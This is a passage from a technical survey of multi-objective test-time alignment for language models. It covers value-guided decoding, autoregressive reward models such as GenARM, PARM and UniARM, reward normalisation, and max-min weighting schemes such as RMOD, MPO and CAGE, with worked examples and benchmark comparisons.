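For problems with checkable answers, Shen and colleagues add the correctness of the final answer, discounted by the number of steps remaining, to a score for the current step, and average over several completions. On competition mathematics, guidance with a model of step correctness raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 68.5% to 76.3%, and guidance with this value model raised it to 79.9%. The explanations' engagement score fell from 0.51 to 0.46. Guiding towards engagement instead raised that score to 0.72, but raised accuracy only to 70.1%.

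A value model with a single output has to run once for every candidate token. Xie and colleagues avoid this in *Merge and Guide* with a value model that scores all the candidates together. Another solution, from Liu, Zhou and colleagues in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024), is to choose single tokens with implicit values, the log-ratios used in proxy-tuning, and to judge longer passages with value models. In their comparison, each worked better than the other at its task.

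### Which values add up?

If U_i(s, v) is the expected value of R_i when the frozen model continues from s and v, the expected weighted reward is exactly Σ_i w_i U_i(s, v), because expectation is linear. A developer can therefore train the value models once and use them with any weights.

These values are correct only if the frozen model writes the rest of the text without guidance. The guides influence every later token, so the optimal policy requires different values. For a single reward, the correct value is its soft value. For several rewards, the weighted sum of soft values is too high by −β log Z(s, v), the divergence correction from token-by-token blending.

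A small example shows both errors. Suppose β = 1, two objectives have equal weight, and the frozen model gives equal probability to three possible first tokens, a, b and c.

- After a, it is equally likely to finish with a response whose rewards are 4 and 0 or one whose rewards are 0 and 4.
- After b, the two equally likely endings have rewards of 4 and 4, or 0 and 0.
- After c, the rewards are always 2.5 and 2.5.

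| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of expected rewards | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Weighted sum of soft values | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Soft value of the weighted reward | 2 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| Probability using expected rewards | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Probability using summed soft values | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Probability under the optimal policy | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Token b is the best choice because guidance can produce its good ending 98% of the time. Expected rewards underrate b because they are calculated for the frozen model alone, which would produce that ending only half the time. Summed soft values rate b correctly but overrate a, after which no ending serves both objectives. Out of a best possible penalised score of 2.76, using expected rewards loses 0.20 and using summed soft values loses 0.19.

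When rewards vary little compared with β, the soft value is approximately

V_i ≈ U_i + Var(R_i) / (2β),

where the variance is over the frozen model's continuations. Expected rewards leave out the variance term. For two objectives, the weighted sum of soft values is too high by about w_1 w_2 Var(R_1 − R_2) / (2β). Both errors shrink as β grows, and the second is small wherever the two rewards rise and fall together. A developer can estimate these variances by sampling a few continuations and scoring them.

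The example also shows that per-objective guides can't be correct at every weighting unless their scores depend on the weights. When all the weight is on either objective alone, a and b are equally good, so accurate guides must score them equally for each objective. Any weighted sum of those scores is then also equal for a and b, but at equal weights b is better by 1.33.

### Retraining the value models on guided text

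*PITA* (2025) explains that soft values are hard to learn because they depend on the whole distribution of outcomes after each token, not just the average. Its method replaces the full distribution with an estimate of expected preference under the frozen model, then updates that estimate using preference data on responses from the guided policy.

The example shows how repeated training can help. After the first round, the value of b is 2. With that round's guidance, the model picks the good ending 98% of the time, so the average reward after b is 3.93 and the KL penalty is 0.60. If the second round trains on the reward minus this penalty, b gets its correct value of 3.33. Longer responses need more rounds because each round accounts for the guidance learned in the previous one.

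*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) trains one small value model per objective with an iterative algorithm of this kind, designed to improve the penalised score each round. During generation, it adds up the values using the user's weights. Iteration can correct the underestimate from expected rewards, but it can't make the sum exact for every weighting, because the value models stay the same when the weights change.

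An exact alternative is to train the value models on responses generated under the requested blend. The expected rewards then add up, and subtracting one shared term for the later KL penalty gives the right values for improving that blend. But this requires new training for each weighting, or a value model that takes the weights as input.

Carleton and colleagues report that MAVIS achieves better trade-offs than either a single value model that takes the objective weights as input or tuned single-objective models combined after training. An approximate sum of well-trained values may work better than one network that has to learn every weighting. But in *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues found that adding the predictions of several value models gave poor control over the balance between objectives, so they averaged the models' parameters instead.

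### Rewards made of token probabilities

GenARM, a method by Xu and colleagues, avoids predicting the outcome. It uses an autoregressive reward model (ARM), a language model π_θ whose log-probabilities serve as the reward:

R(x, y) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}).

One pass through this network scores every token in the vocabulary. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, give the loss for a pair in which annotators preferred y⁺ to y⁻:

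−log σ(β_r · [log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − log π_θ(y⁻ | x)]),

where σ turns a difference in reward into a Bradley–Terry probability and β_r sets the scale. With one ARM per objective, the next-token distribution is proportional to

π_ref(v | s) · Π_i π_θi(v | s)^(w_i/β).

The form of the reward is less restrictive than it looks, because for any reward R, the distribution proportional to exp(R) has log-probabilities equal to R minus a constant for each prompt, and that constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Applying the rule token by token is still only approximate, as it is when averaging logits.

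The loss resembles DPO's, except that it does not divide π_θ by a reference model, so the probabilities the guide assigns as a general language model also count as reward. If a guide starts as a copy of the frozen model and learns nothing, proxy-tuning would divide it by its untuned version and leave the frozen model unchanged, while GenARM would multiply the two copies together. If the frozen model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, GenARM would change them to 0.69 and 0.31 at β = 1, and to 0.99 and 0.01 at β = 0.1, where the exponents add up to 11.

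*LLMdoctor* raises a different objection, that the loss constrains only the total reward of a response. The guide can reach the right total by giving high scores to words such as "and" or "the", leaving too little credit for the few tokens that readers care about.

Its own method first estimates each token's credit. The frozen model, called the patient, computes the probability of every token in an annotated response twice, once when instructed to be helpful and once when instructed to leave out important information. Tokens whose log-probabilities differ a lot between the two count as important. They get a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative one in rejected responses. Less important tokens, those below a threshold, get zero reward.

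A smaller model, the doctor, then learns from these rewards. Each prefix s has a "flow" F(s), computed from the token rewards and a learned value. For every stretch of text from a prefix s_m to a longer prefix s_n, training pushes the doctor towards the condition

log F(s_n) − log F(s_m) = Σ log π_doctor(next token),

where the sum runs over the tokens in between. A 100-token response has 5,050 such stretches. This is less extra information than it may seem, because the conditions for the 100 single-token steps imply all the others, and all of them derive from one human judgement.

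In the test against DPO, LLMdoctor scored 61%, which fell to 53% without the flow conditions and 57% without the threshold. For several objectives, LLMdoctor multiplies the frozen patient model's probabilities by those of one doctor model per objective, each with its own exponent. The paper's plot for helpfulness and harmlessness shows LLMdoctor ahead of its competitors throughout, but gives no numbers.

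### One guide for all weightings

Lin and colleagues argue that separately trained ARMs can conflict when their scores are added. PARM replaces them with a single ARM that takes the objective weights as input. Most of its parameters are fixed, and a low-rank adapter changes the network by B · W · A, where B and A are thin matrices and W is a small square matrix. Part of W is the same for all users, and a linear layer computes the rest from the requested objective weights. Each training step draws a random weighting and minimises Σ_i w_i · loss_i.

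Training the guide on the weighted loss does not produce exactly the weighted reward. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a response is preferred equals the weighted average of the probabilities for each objective, which is a linear pool. The weighted reward averages the log-odds instead, which gives a logarithmic pool.

The difference can reverse a preference. Suppose people judging harmlessness would choose response A over response B 99.9% of the time, and people judging helpfulness would choose A 20% of the time. With weights of 0.3 on harmlessness and 0.7 on helpfulness, the averaged probability of choosing A is 44%, so the guide learns to favour B. The weighted reward gives A a probability of 75%, so it favours A.

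*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss that partly corrects this. In this loss, each pair's label depends on which response has the higher weighted reward. UniARM also changes how the requested weights enter the network. All objectives share one set of features, and the requested weights determine how much to scale and shift each feature. The developer can merge the scaling and shifting into the network's parameters before generation, so they add no delay.

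### Comparisons with multi-objective decoding

Lin and colleagues tested PARM against MOD, rewarded soups and GenARM on helpfulness and harmlessness. Alpaca-7B was the frozen model and the starting point for both the guides and the DPO-tuned models that MOD combined. They trained on 8,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, tested on about 1,500 prompts with eleven weightings of the two objectives, and scored the responses with two public reward models. The UniARM paper repeated the comparison a year later with the same base model and scoring models but a lower limit on response length.

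The table gives hypervolume and what both papers call the mean inner product, which is simply the weighted reward averaged over the eleven weightings.

| | Hypervolume, PARM paper | Weighted reward, PARM paper | Hypervolume, UniARM paper | Weighted reward, UniARM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
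| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.2 | 3.58 |

GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD but a lower weighted reward in both tests. Unlike hypervolume, weighted reward depends on how good the results are at the weighting the user asked for, so GenARM apparently reaches good compromises, but often not the requested ones. PARM and UniARM beat MOD on both measures.

As in the original MOD experiments, neither measure includes the KL penalty. MOD's exponents add up to 1, but the guided methods' exponents add up to 2 at β = 1, the setting in these tests, so part of their lead may come from moving further from the frozen model. MOD's single-objective models also used training settings chosen for GenARM.

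The source of the labels may favour UniARM. The UniARM paper describes labelling the training pairs with public reward models, so the guide may have learned the graders' preferences. But the second loss, which relies most directly on reward scores, explains only part of the lead. Without it, UniARM still has a hypervolume of 123.5 and a weighted reward of 3.23.

### Small guides for large models

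The same 7-billion-parameter guides can steer Alpaca-65B. To avoid the cost of tuning 65-billion-parameter models for an ordinary MOD baseline, Lin and colleagues used the variant of MOD in which small DPO-tuned models guide a large one. The results on helpfulness and harmlessness follow.

| | Hypervolume | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| MOD with small models | 96.6 | 2.94 |
| GenARM | 114.8 | 1.81 |
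| PARM | 121.7 | 3.46 |

In the UniARM paper's version of this test, PARM scored 120.9 and 3.52, and UniARM scored 131.8 and 3.76. UniARM's lead is smaller here than with the 7-billion-parameter frozen model.

Both papers also balanced helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at 36 weightings. They used dialogue prompts from HH-RLHF and scored the responses with three public reward models. The last column gives their published timings, converted to milliseconds per token.

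| Guides and frozen model | Method | Hypervolume | Weighted reward | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B guiding 7B | MOD with small models | 42.9 | 0.92 | 115 |
| | GenARM | 44.4 | 0.93 | 95 |
| | PARM | 82.1 | 1.42 | 76 |
| 7B guiding 13B | GenARM | 97.4 | 1.07 | 145 |
| | PARM | 119.2 | 1.21 | 68 |
| | UniARM | 125.6 | 1.34 | 68 |

With three objectives, separate guides, whether ARMs or DPO-tuned models, do much worse than a conditioned guide in the first test. The gap is smaller in the second test. The two tests also used different GPUs, so timings are comparable only within each test.

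*LLMdoctor* used a single 7-billion-parameter doctor to guide models of up to 70 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, the guided 70-billion-parameter model beat a fixed 7-billion-parameter model 82.5% of the time after correcting for response length, compared with 82.0% for a 70-billion-parameter model tuned directly with DPO.

Stronger guidance preserves less of the large model's ability. *LLMdoctor* proves that as the exponent on the guide grows, the decoder ends up choosing only the tokens the guide scores highest, and the large model only breaks ties. The paper presents this as a weakness of earlier methods, but its own decoding rule has the same form, so the theorem applies to it too.

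The three-objective UniARM test used β = 0.1, which raises the guide's probabilities to the 10th power. If the guide assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the second can overtake the first only if the frozen model gives it at least 165 times the first's probability. The large frozen model therefore mainly affects choices between tokens that the guide rates as nearly equally likely.

### Cost per token

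Guides save computation only when they are smaller than the frozen model. In the Alpaca-7B test, GenARM needs three passes through a 7-billion-parameter network for every token, one for the frozen model and one for each of the two objectives. MOD and PARM each need two. With three objectives, a 70-billion-parameter frozen model and 7-billion-parameter guides, GenARM uses 91 billion parameters in total and PARM uses 77 billion. MOD would use 210 billion for three 70-billion-parameter policies, unless the policies shared a network through adapters.

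The time saved by merging the guides also depends on their size. Lin and colleagues describe PARM as faster than GenARM by a factor equal to the number of objectives, but that applies only to the guides. Replacing three 1.1-billion-parameter guides with one reduced the total time by a fifth, because the frozen model's pass took most of the time. With 7-billion-parameter guides, the reduction was more than half.

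Choosing between whole steps adds computation in a different way, because the program discards most of the text it generates. In a test by Shen and colleagues with five candidates per step, guided generation took 39 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for choosing candidates at random. It took 165 seconds when the program reprocessed the earlier text at every step instead of keeping the model's intermediate results in memory.

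## How should the weights be set, and what do they mean?

A weight of 0.5 on helpfulness sounds as if helpfulness should count for half, but its effect depends on the numbers the helpfulness reward happens to use. The optimal policy depends only on the products w_i R_i, so doubling R_1 does the same as doubling w_1. With equal weights, a doubled R_1 gives

0.5 · 2R_1 + 0.5 · R_2 = 1.5 · (2/3 · R_1 + 1/3 · R_2).

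This is the same objective as one with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a penalty strength of β/1.5. Blending finished models has the same problem, because a specialist trained on 2R_1 has twice the influence at the same exponent, as does one trained with half the β.

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a simple reinforcement learning example to show that a weight's effect depends on the scale of its reward. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the trained policy preferred the action that was best for the second objective. Multiplying the first reward by 20 made the policy prefer the first objective's action, because that objective's effective weight rose to 2, compared with 0.9 for the second. The paper's method replaces weights with a limit on how far each objective may move the policy at each update, measured in KL divergence. Rescaling a reward does not affect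 this limit.

### Putting rewards on one scale

The usual remedy is to subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A weight then sets how much one standard deviation of that reward counts. Only the division matters for a weighted sum, and the developer has to decide which responses to calculate the standard deviation from.

Each reward must be normalized separately, as in *MO-GRPO* (2025). Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first and divides by the standard deviation of the total, which leaves their proportions unchanged. In a three-reward example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), the variance of one reward makes up 91% of the sum that determines this standard deviation.

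Statistics collected during training also drift as the policy changes. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) therefore calculates them once from the initial model's responses and keeps them fixed.

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, instead normalise scores at every step of generation. Their program generates seven continuations, scores them on each objective, and rescales each objective's scores across the seven. They prove that without rescaling, an objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores, and that with rescaling, its influence depends only on its weight.

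Rescaling can exaggerate small differences. Suppose two continuations score 0.2 and 0.8 for helpfulness, and 0.91 and 0.90 for harmlessness. After rescaling, both differences are the same size, so the continuations tie at equal weights, although the second is far more helpful and almost as harmless. Rescaling also changes the effective relative weight of the rewards at every step, so the complete response no longer maximises any one weighted sum.

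### Which balances can weights reach?

A policy is efficient if no other policy does better on one reward, or stays closer to the reference, without doing worse on something else. If policies are unrestricted, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum. The argument starts with a mixture that picks one of two policies at random for each response. Its expected rewards are exactly the averages of the two policies' expected rewards, because expected reward is linear in the policy. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most the average of theirs, because KL is convex.

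The attainable combinations of R_1, R_2 and closeness to the reference, together with everything worse, therefore form a region without dents. At each efficient point a flat plane touches the region from outside, and the plane's slopes supply coefficients a_1, a_2 and b such that the policy maximises

a_1 · E[R_1] + a_2 · E[R_2] − b · KL(π‖π_ref).

Dividing a_1, a_2 and b by a_1 + a_2 gives weights that sum to one and a penalty strength β = b / (a_1 + a_2). Apart from the limiting cases where β is zero or infinite, this is the standard objective.

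Reaching every efficient trade-off therefore requires varying β as well as the weights. With β fixed, varying the weights for two objectives traces a single curve on the surface of efficient trade-offs. A program that blends already trained models can reach points off this curve by letting the exponents sum to a number s other than 1 and giving the reference model the exponent 1 − s, which changes the penalty strength to β/s.

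Token-level products lose the guarantee because they are not the optimal policies. In the earlier example, two specialists matched after the opening "b" and differed after "a", but both gave each opening a probability of 0.5. The token-level product therefore begins with "a" half the time at every weighting, so no choice of weights can make it avoid the bad opening. When the specialists are imperfect, the weights balance the implicit rewards they learned instead of the intended ones. When a developer trains a network of limited capacity on a weighted sum, the region can have dents, because a single network usually cannot express a random mixture of two networks.

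When a search returns one response from a short list, there can also be candidates that no weights will select. Suppose three candidates score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. The third is the only compromise, but with weights that sum to one, its weighted score is always 0.4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 0.5. Karmakar and colleagues prove that weights can select any candidate on the outer hull of the scores, and they acknowledge that normalisation doesn't make the others selectable.

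### Does behaviour change smoothly with the weight?

For the whole-response mixture of two objectives, with weight w on R_1 and 1 − w on R_2, differentiating the expected rewards gives

d/dw E[R_1 − R_2] = Var(R_1 − R_2) / β,

where the variance is over responses from the mixture. The balance always moves towards the objective that gains weight. The expected value of R_1 itself need not rise. If R_2 were simply 2R_1, the weighted reward would be (2 − w)R_1, and moving weight to R_1 would lower both.

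The formula also shows that a small β makes the change abrupt. In the earlier example about inflation, raising the weight on accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the probability of the textbook definition from 0.36 to 0.42 if β = 1, but from 0.27 to 0.73 if β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the plain explanation keeps at least 95% of the probability as the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6. As with MOD's search, averaging over many prompts hides these jumps, which probably helps explain why measured curves, such as those for formality and cheerfulness in model arithmetic, look smooth.

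### Weights for the worst case

Sometimes nobody can supply a figure, and the developer mainly wants to avoid neglecting any objective. Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), from *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, treats this as a game in which an opponent picks the weights. For the next block of text z, after the text s, it looks for

max over π, min over w of Σ_i w_i · E_π[U_i(s, z)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

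where U_i is a value model's prediction of the final reward R_i. The order of max and min can be swapped, because the expression is linear in w and concave in π. The best policy for given weights then has the usual exponential form, and only the weights remain to be found:

w* = the weights that minimise log Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · exp(Σ_i w_i U_i(s, z) / β).

This is a convex problem with one variable per objective. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and those with zero weight have one at least as high.

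In practice, the program samples 16 blocks of 16 tokens each from the frozen model and scores them with the value models. It starts with equal weights and adjusts them by repeated gradient steps to lower the sum. It then keeps the block with the highest weighted value and repeats the process for the next block. The weights therefore change during a response.

The main test used Gemma-2-2B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The lower of the two average rewards was 1.27 with RMOD and 1.12 with the same procedure at equal weights. When GPT-4o judged 1,024 responses by their worse score, RMOD beat the reference model 59.1% of the time and equal weights beat it 57.6% of the time. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference is weak evidence for the computed weights. Computing the weights only slightly increased generation time, from 3.14 to 3.28 seconds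 per 100 tokens, but generating a single response without guidance took 0.32 seconds.

A deeper objection is that "worst" has no meaning until the rewards share a zero point. Subtracting 5 from every humour score doesn't change which policy maximises a fixed weighted sum, but in RMOD it could make humour the worst objective on every prompt and give it all the weight. The researchers normalised the rewards for one dataset, but the choice of normalisation then determines what counts as equally bad.

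### Weights from the specialists alone

Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, applies the same max-min idea to finished single-objective models. It first subtracts the soft value V_i from each reward, and then looks for

max over π, min over i of E_π[R_i − V_i] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The solution is a geometric mixture of the specialists, with the weights that minimise the average of log Z over prompts. To find them, the algorithm starts from equal weights and repeats three steps:

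1. It samples a prompt and several responses from the reference model.
2. It estimates log Z from the specialists' probabilities for those responses, and calculates how the estimate changes with each weight.
3. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η · gradient), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

This is mirror descent, and the output is the average of the weights over all steps. The estimate in step 2 should divide each product of probabilities by the response's reference probability, because the responses were sampled from the reference. The published algorithm omits the division, so it counts likely responses too heavily.

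Each objective's score is J_i(π) = V_i − β KL(π‖π_i), as shown earlier. MPO subtracts V_i, which leaves −β KL(π‖π_i), so it finds the policy whose largest divergence from any specialist is as small as possible. With two specialists, that policy is the blend equally far from both. The subtraction removes only the rewards' offsets, although Wang and colleagues say it puts the rewards on a shared scale. Doubling a reward still moves its specialist further from the reference, which also moves the blend.

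In a first experiment with LLaMA 3.2-3B, the algorithm set the weights to 0.386 for positive film reviews and 0.614 for short ones. These weights did better on the max-min objective than the six evenly spaced weights also tested. A second experiment used Qwen 2.5-7B and three objectives. The table shows how often GPT judges preferred each model to the reference, as a percentage with ties excluded. MaxMin-RLHF retrains a model for the worst objective.

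| | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, β = 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| Rewarded soups, β = 0.1 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| MPO, β = 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| Rewarded soups, β = 0.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, β = 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |

MPO has the highest minimum at both settings. But the reference model would score 50 against itself, so at β = 0.1 its minimum is higher than that of any method compared. The rewarded-soups baseline averages the specialists' parameters with equal weights. The comparison doesn't include an equal-weight mixture of their output distributions, so it can't show how much of MPO's lead comes from the computed weights and how much from combining outputs instead of parameters.

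At β = 0.1, the humour model received almost no weight. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmless model was already humorous enough, though this would not satisfy a user who wanted jokes. A specialist model gets no weight when the blend of the other models is already closer to it, as measured by divergence, than to those models.

### Objectives as parties to a bargain

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, keep the user's weights but change how the objectives combine. They borrow a model from economics in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interest. Here the agent is a frozen language model and each objective is a party. Objective j values token v at w_j q_j(v), where q_j comes from a guide model, and offers a payment y_j(v) between zero and that value. The language model responds with

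π(v) ∝ π_ref(v) · exp(Σ_j y_j(v) / τ),

where τ does the work of β. Each objective chooses its payments to maximise Σ_v π(v) · [w_j q_j(v) − y_j(v)], which is what it gains minus what it pays. The payments together must also outweigh the model's KL cost. At every token, the program considers the 50 likeliest candidates and solves each objective's problem with the others' payments held fixed, repeating this until the payments stop changing.

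Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that the equilibrium of their method, CAGE, maximises a single number, although the method is meant to avoid collapsing the objectives into one. That number is the user's weighted sum minus Jτ · KL(π‖π_ref) and a further penalty for making any token much less likely than under the reference. J is the number of objectives, so adding a third objective with a tiny weight would strengthen the KL penalty by 50%. The theorem can't be right at a weight of exactly zero, where the third party can't pay anything and has no effect on the outcome.

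On helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, CAGE reached a hypervolume of 261, compared with 114 for MOD, 111 for GenARM and 103 for PARM. That is a gain of 129% over MOD, though Chen and colleagues describe it as more than 200%. Part of the gain may come from stronger steering, since hypervolume ignores the distance from the reference. With two objectives and τ = 0.1, the theorem's KL penalty strength is 0.2, whereas the GenARM baseline added its guides with exponents that sum to one. In a test with three objectives, CAGE scored only slightly higher than GenARM, 7.26 against 7.17, and it did worse when balancing only harmlessness and humour. It took 67.0 seconds per prompt, three times as long as GenARM.

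### Weights that change with the prompt or the token

The theorem about geometric mixtures allows different weights for different prompts, such as more weight on caution for medical questions, but choosing them is difficult. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* mentions methods that give more weight to the models that best predict the prompt, or that learn a user's weights from earlier conversations, but notes that this information may be missing or misleading.

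If the weights change between tokens, each token counts according to the weights used to pick it, so the total generally doesn't equal any weighted sum of scores for the complete response. Changing the weights can still be sensible if an objective matters mostly in one place, as refusals do in the first few words. RMOD's weights instead shift as the predicted values change. In one response, they moved back and forth between safety and following instructions, which makes it hard to tell a user in advance what balance they will get.

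### The case for fixed weights

A fixed weight chosen by the user avoids these complications. It needs no value models or solver, applies the same formula to every prompt, and doesn't change when a constant is added to a reward. If the developer chooses the weight by looking at results, the units of the rewards don't matter either.

Users can't guess the right weights beforehand. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* gives the example of someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, asks for 0.75 and 0.25, and gets behaviour they did not intend. The paper proposes a short menu of tested presets, which works because a policy that is optimal for one set of weights is nearly optimal for similar ones. The presets should be closer together near zero, because with even steps of 0.1, a user who wants a weight of 0.05 on an objective may end up with 0.1, which doubles its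 influence.
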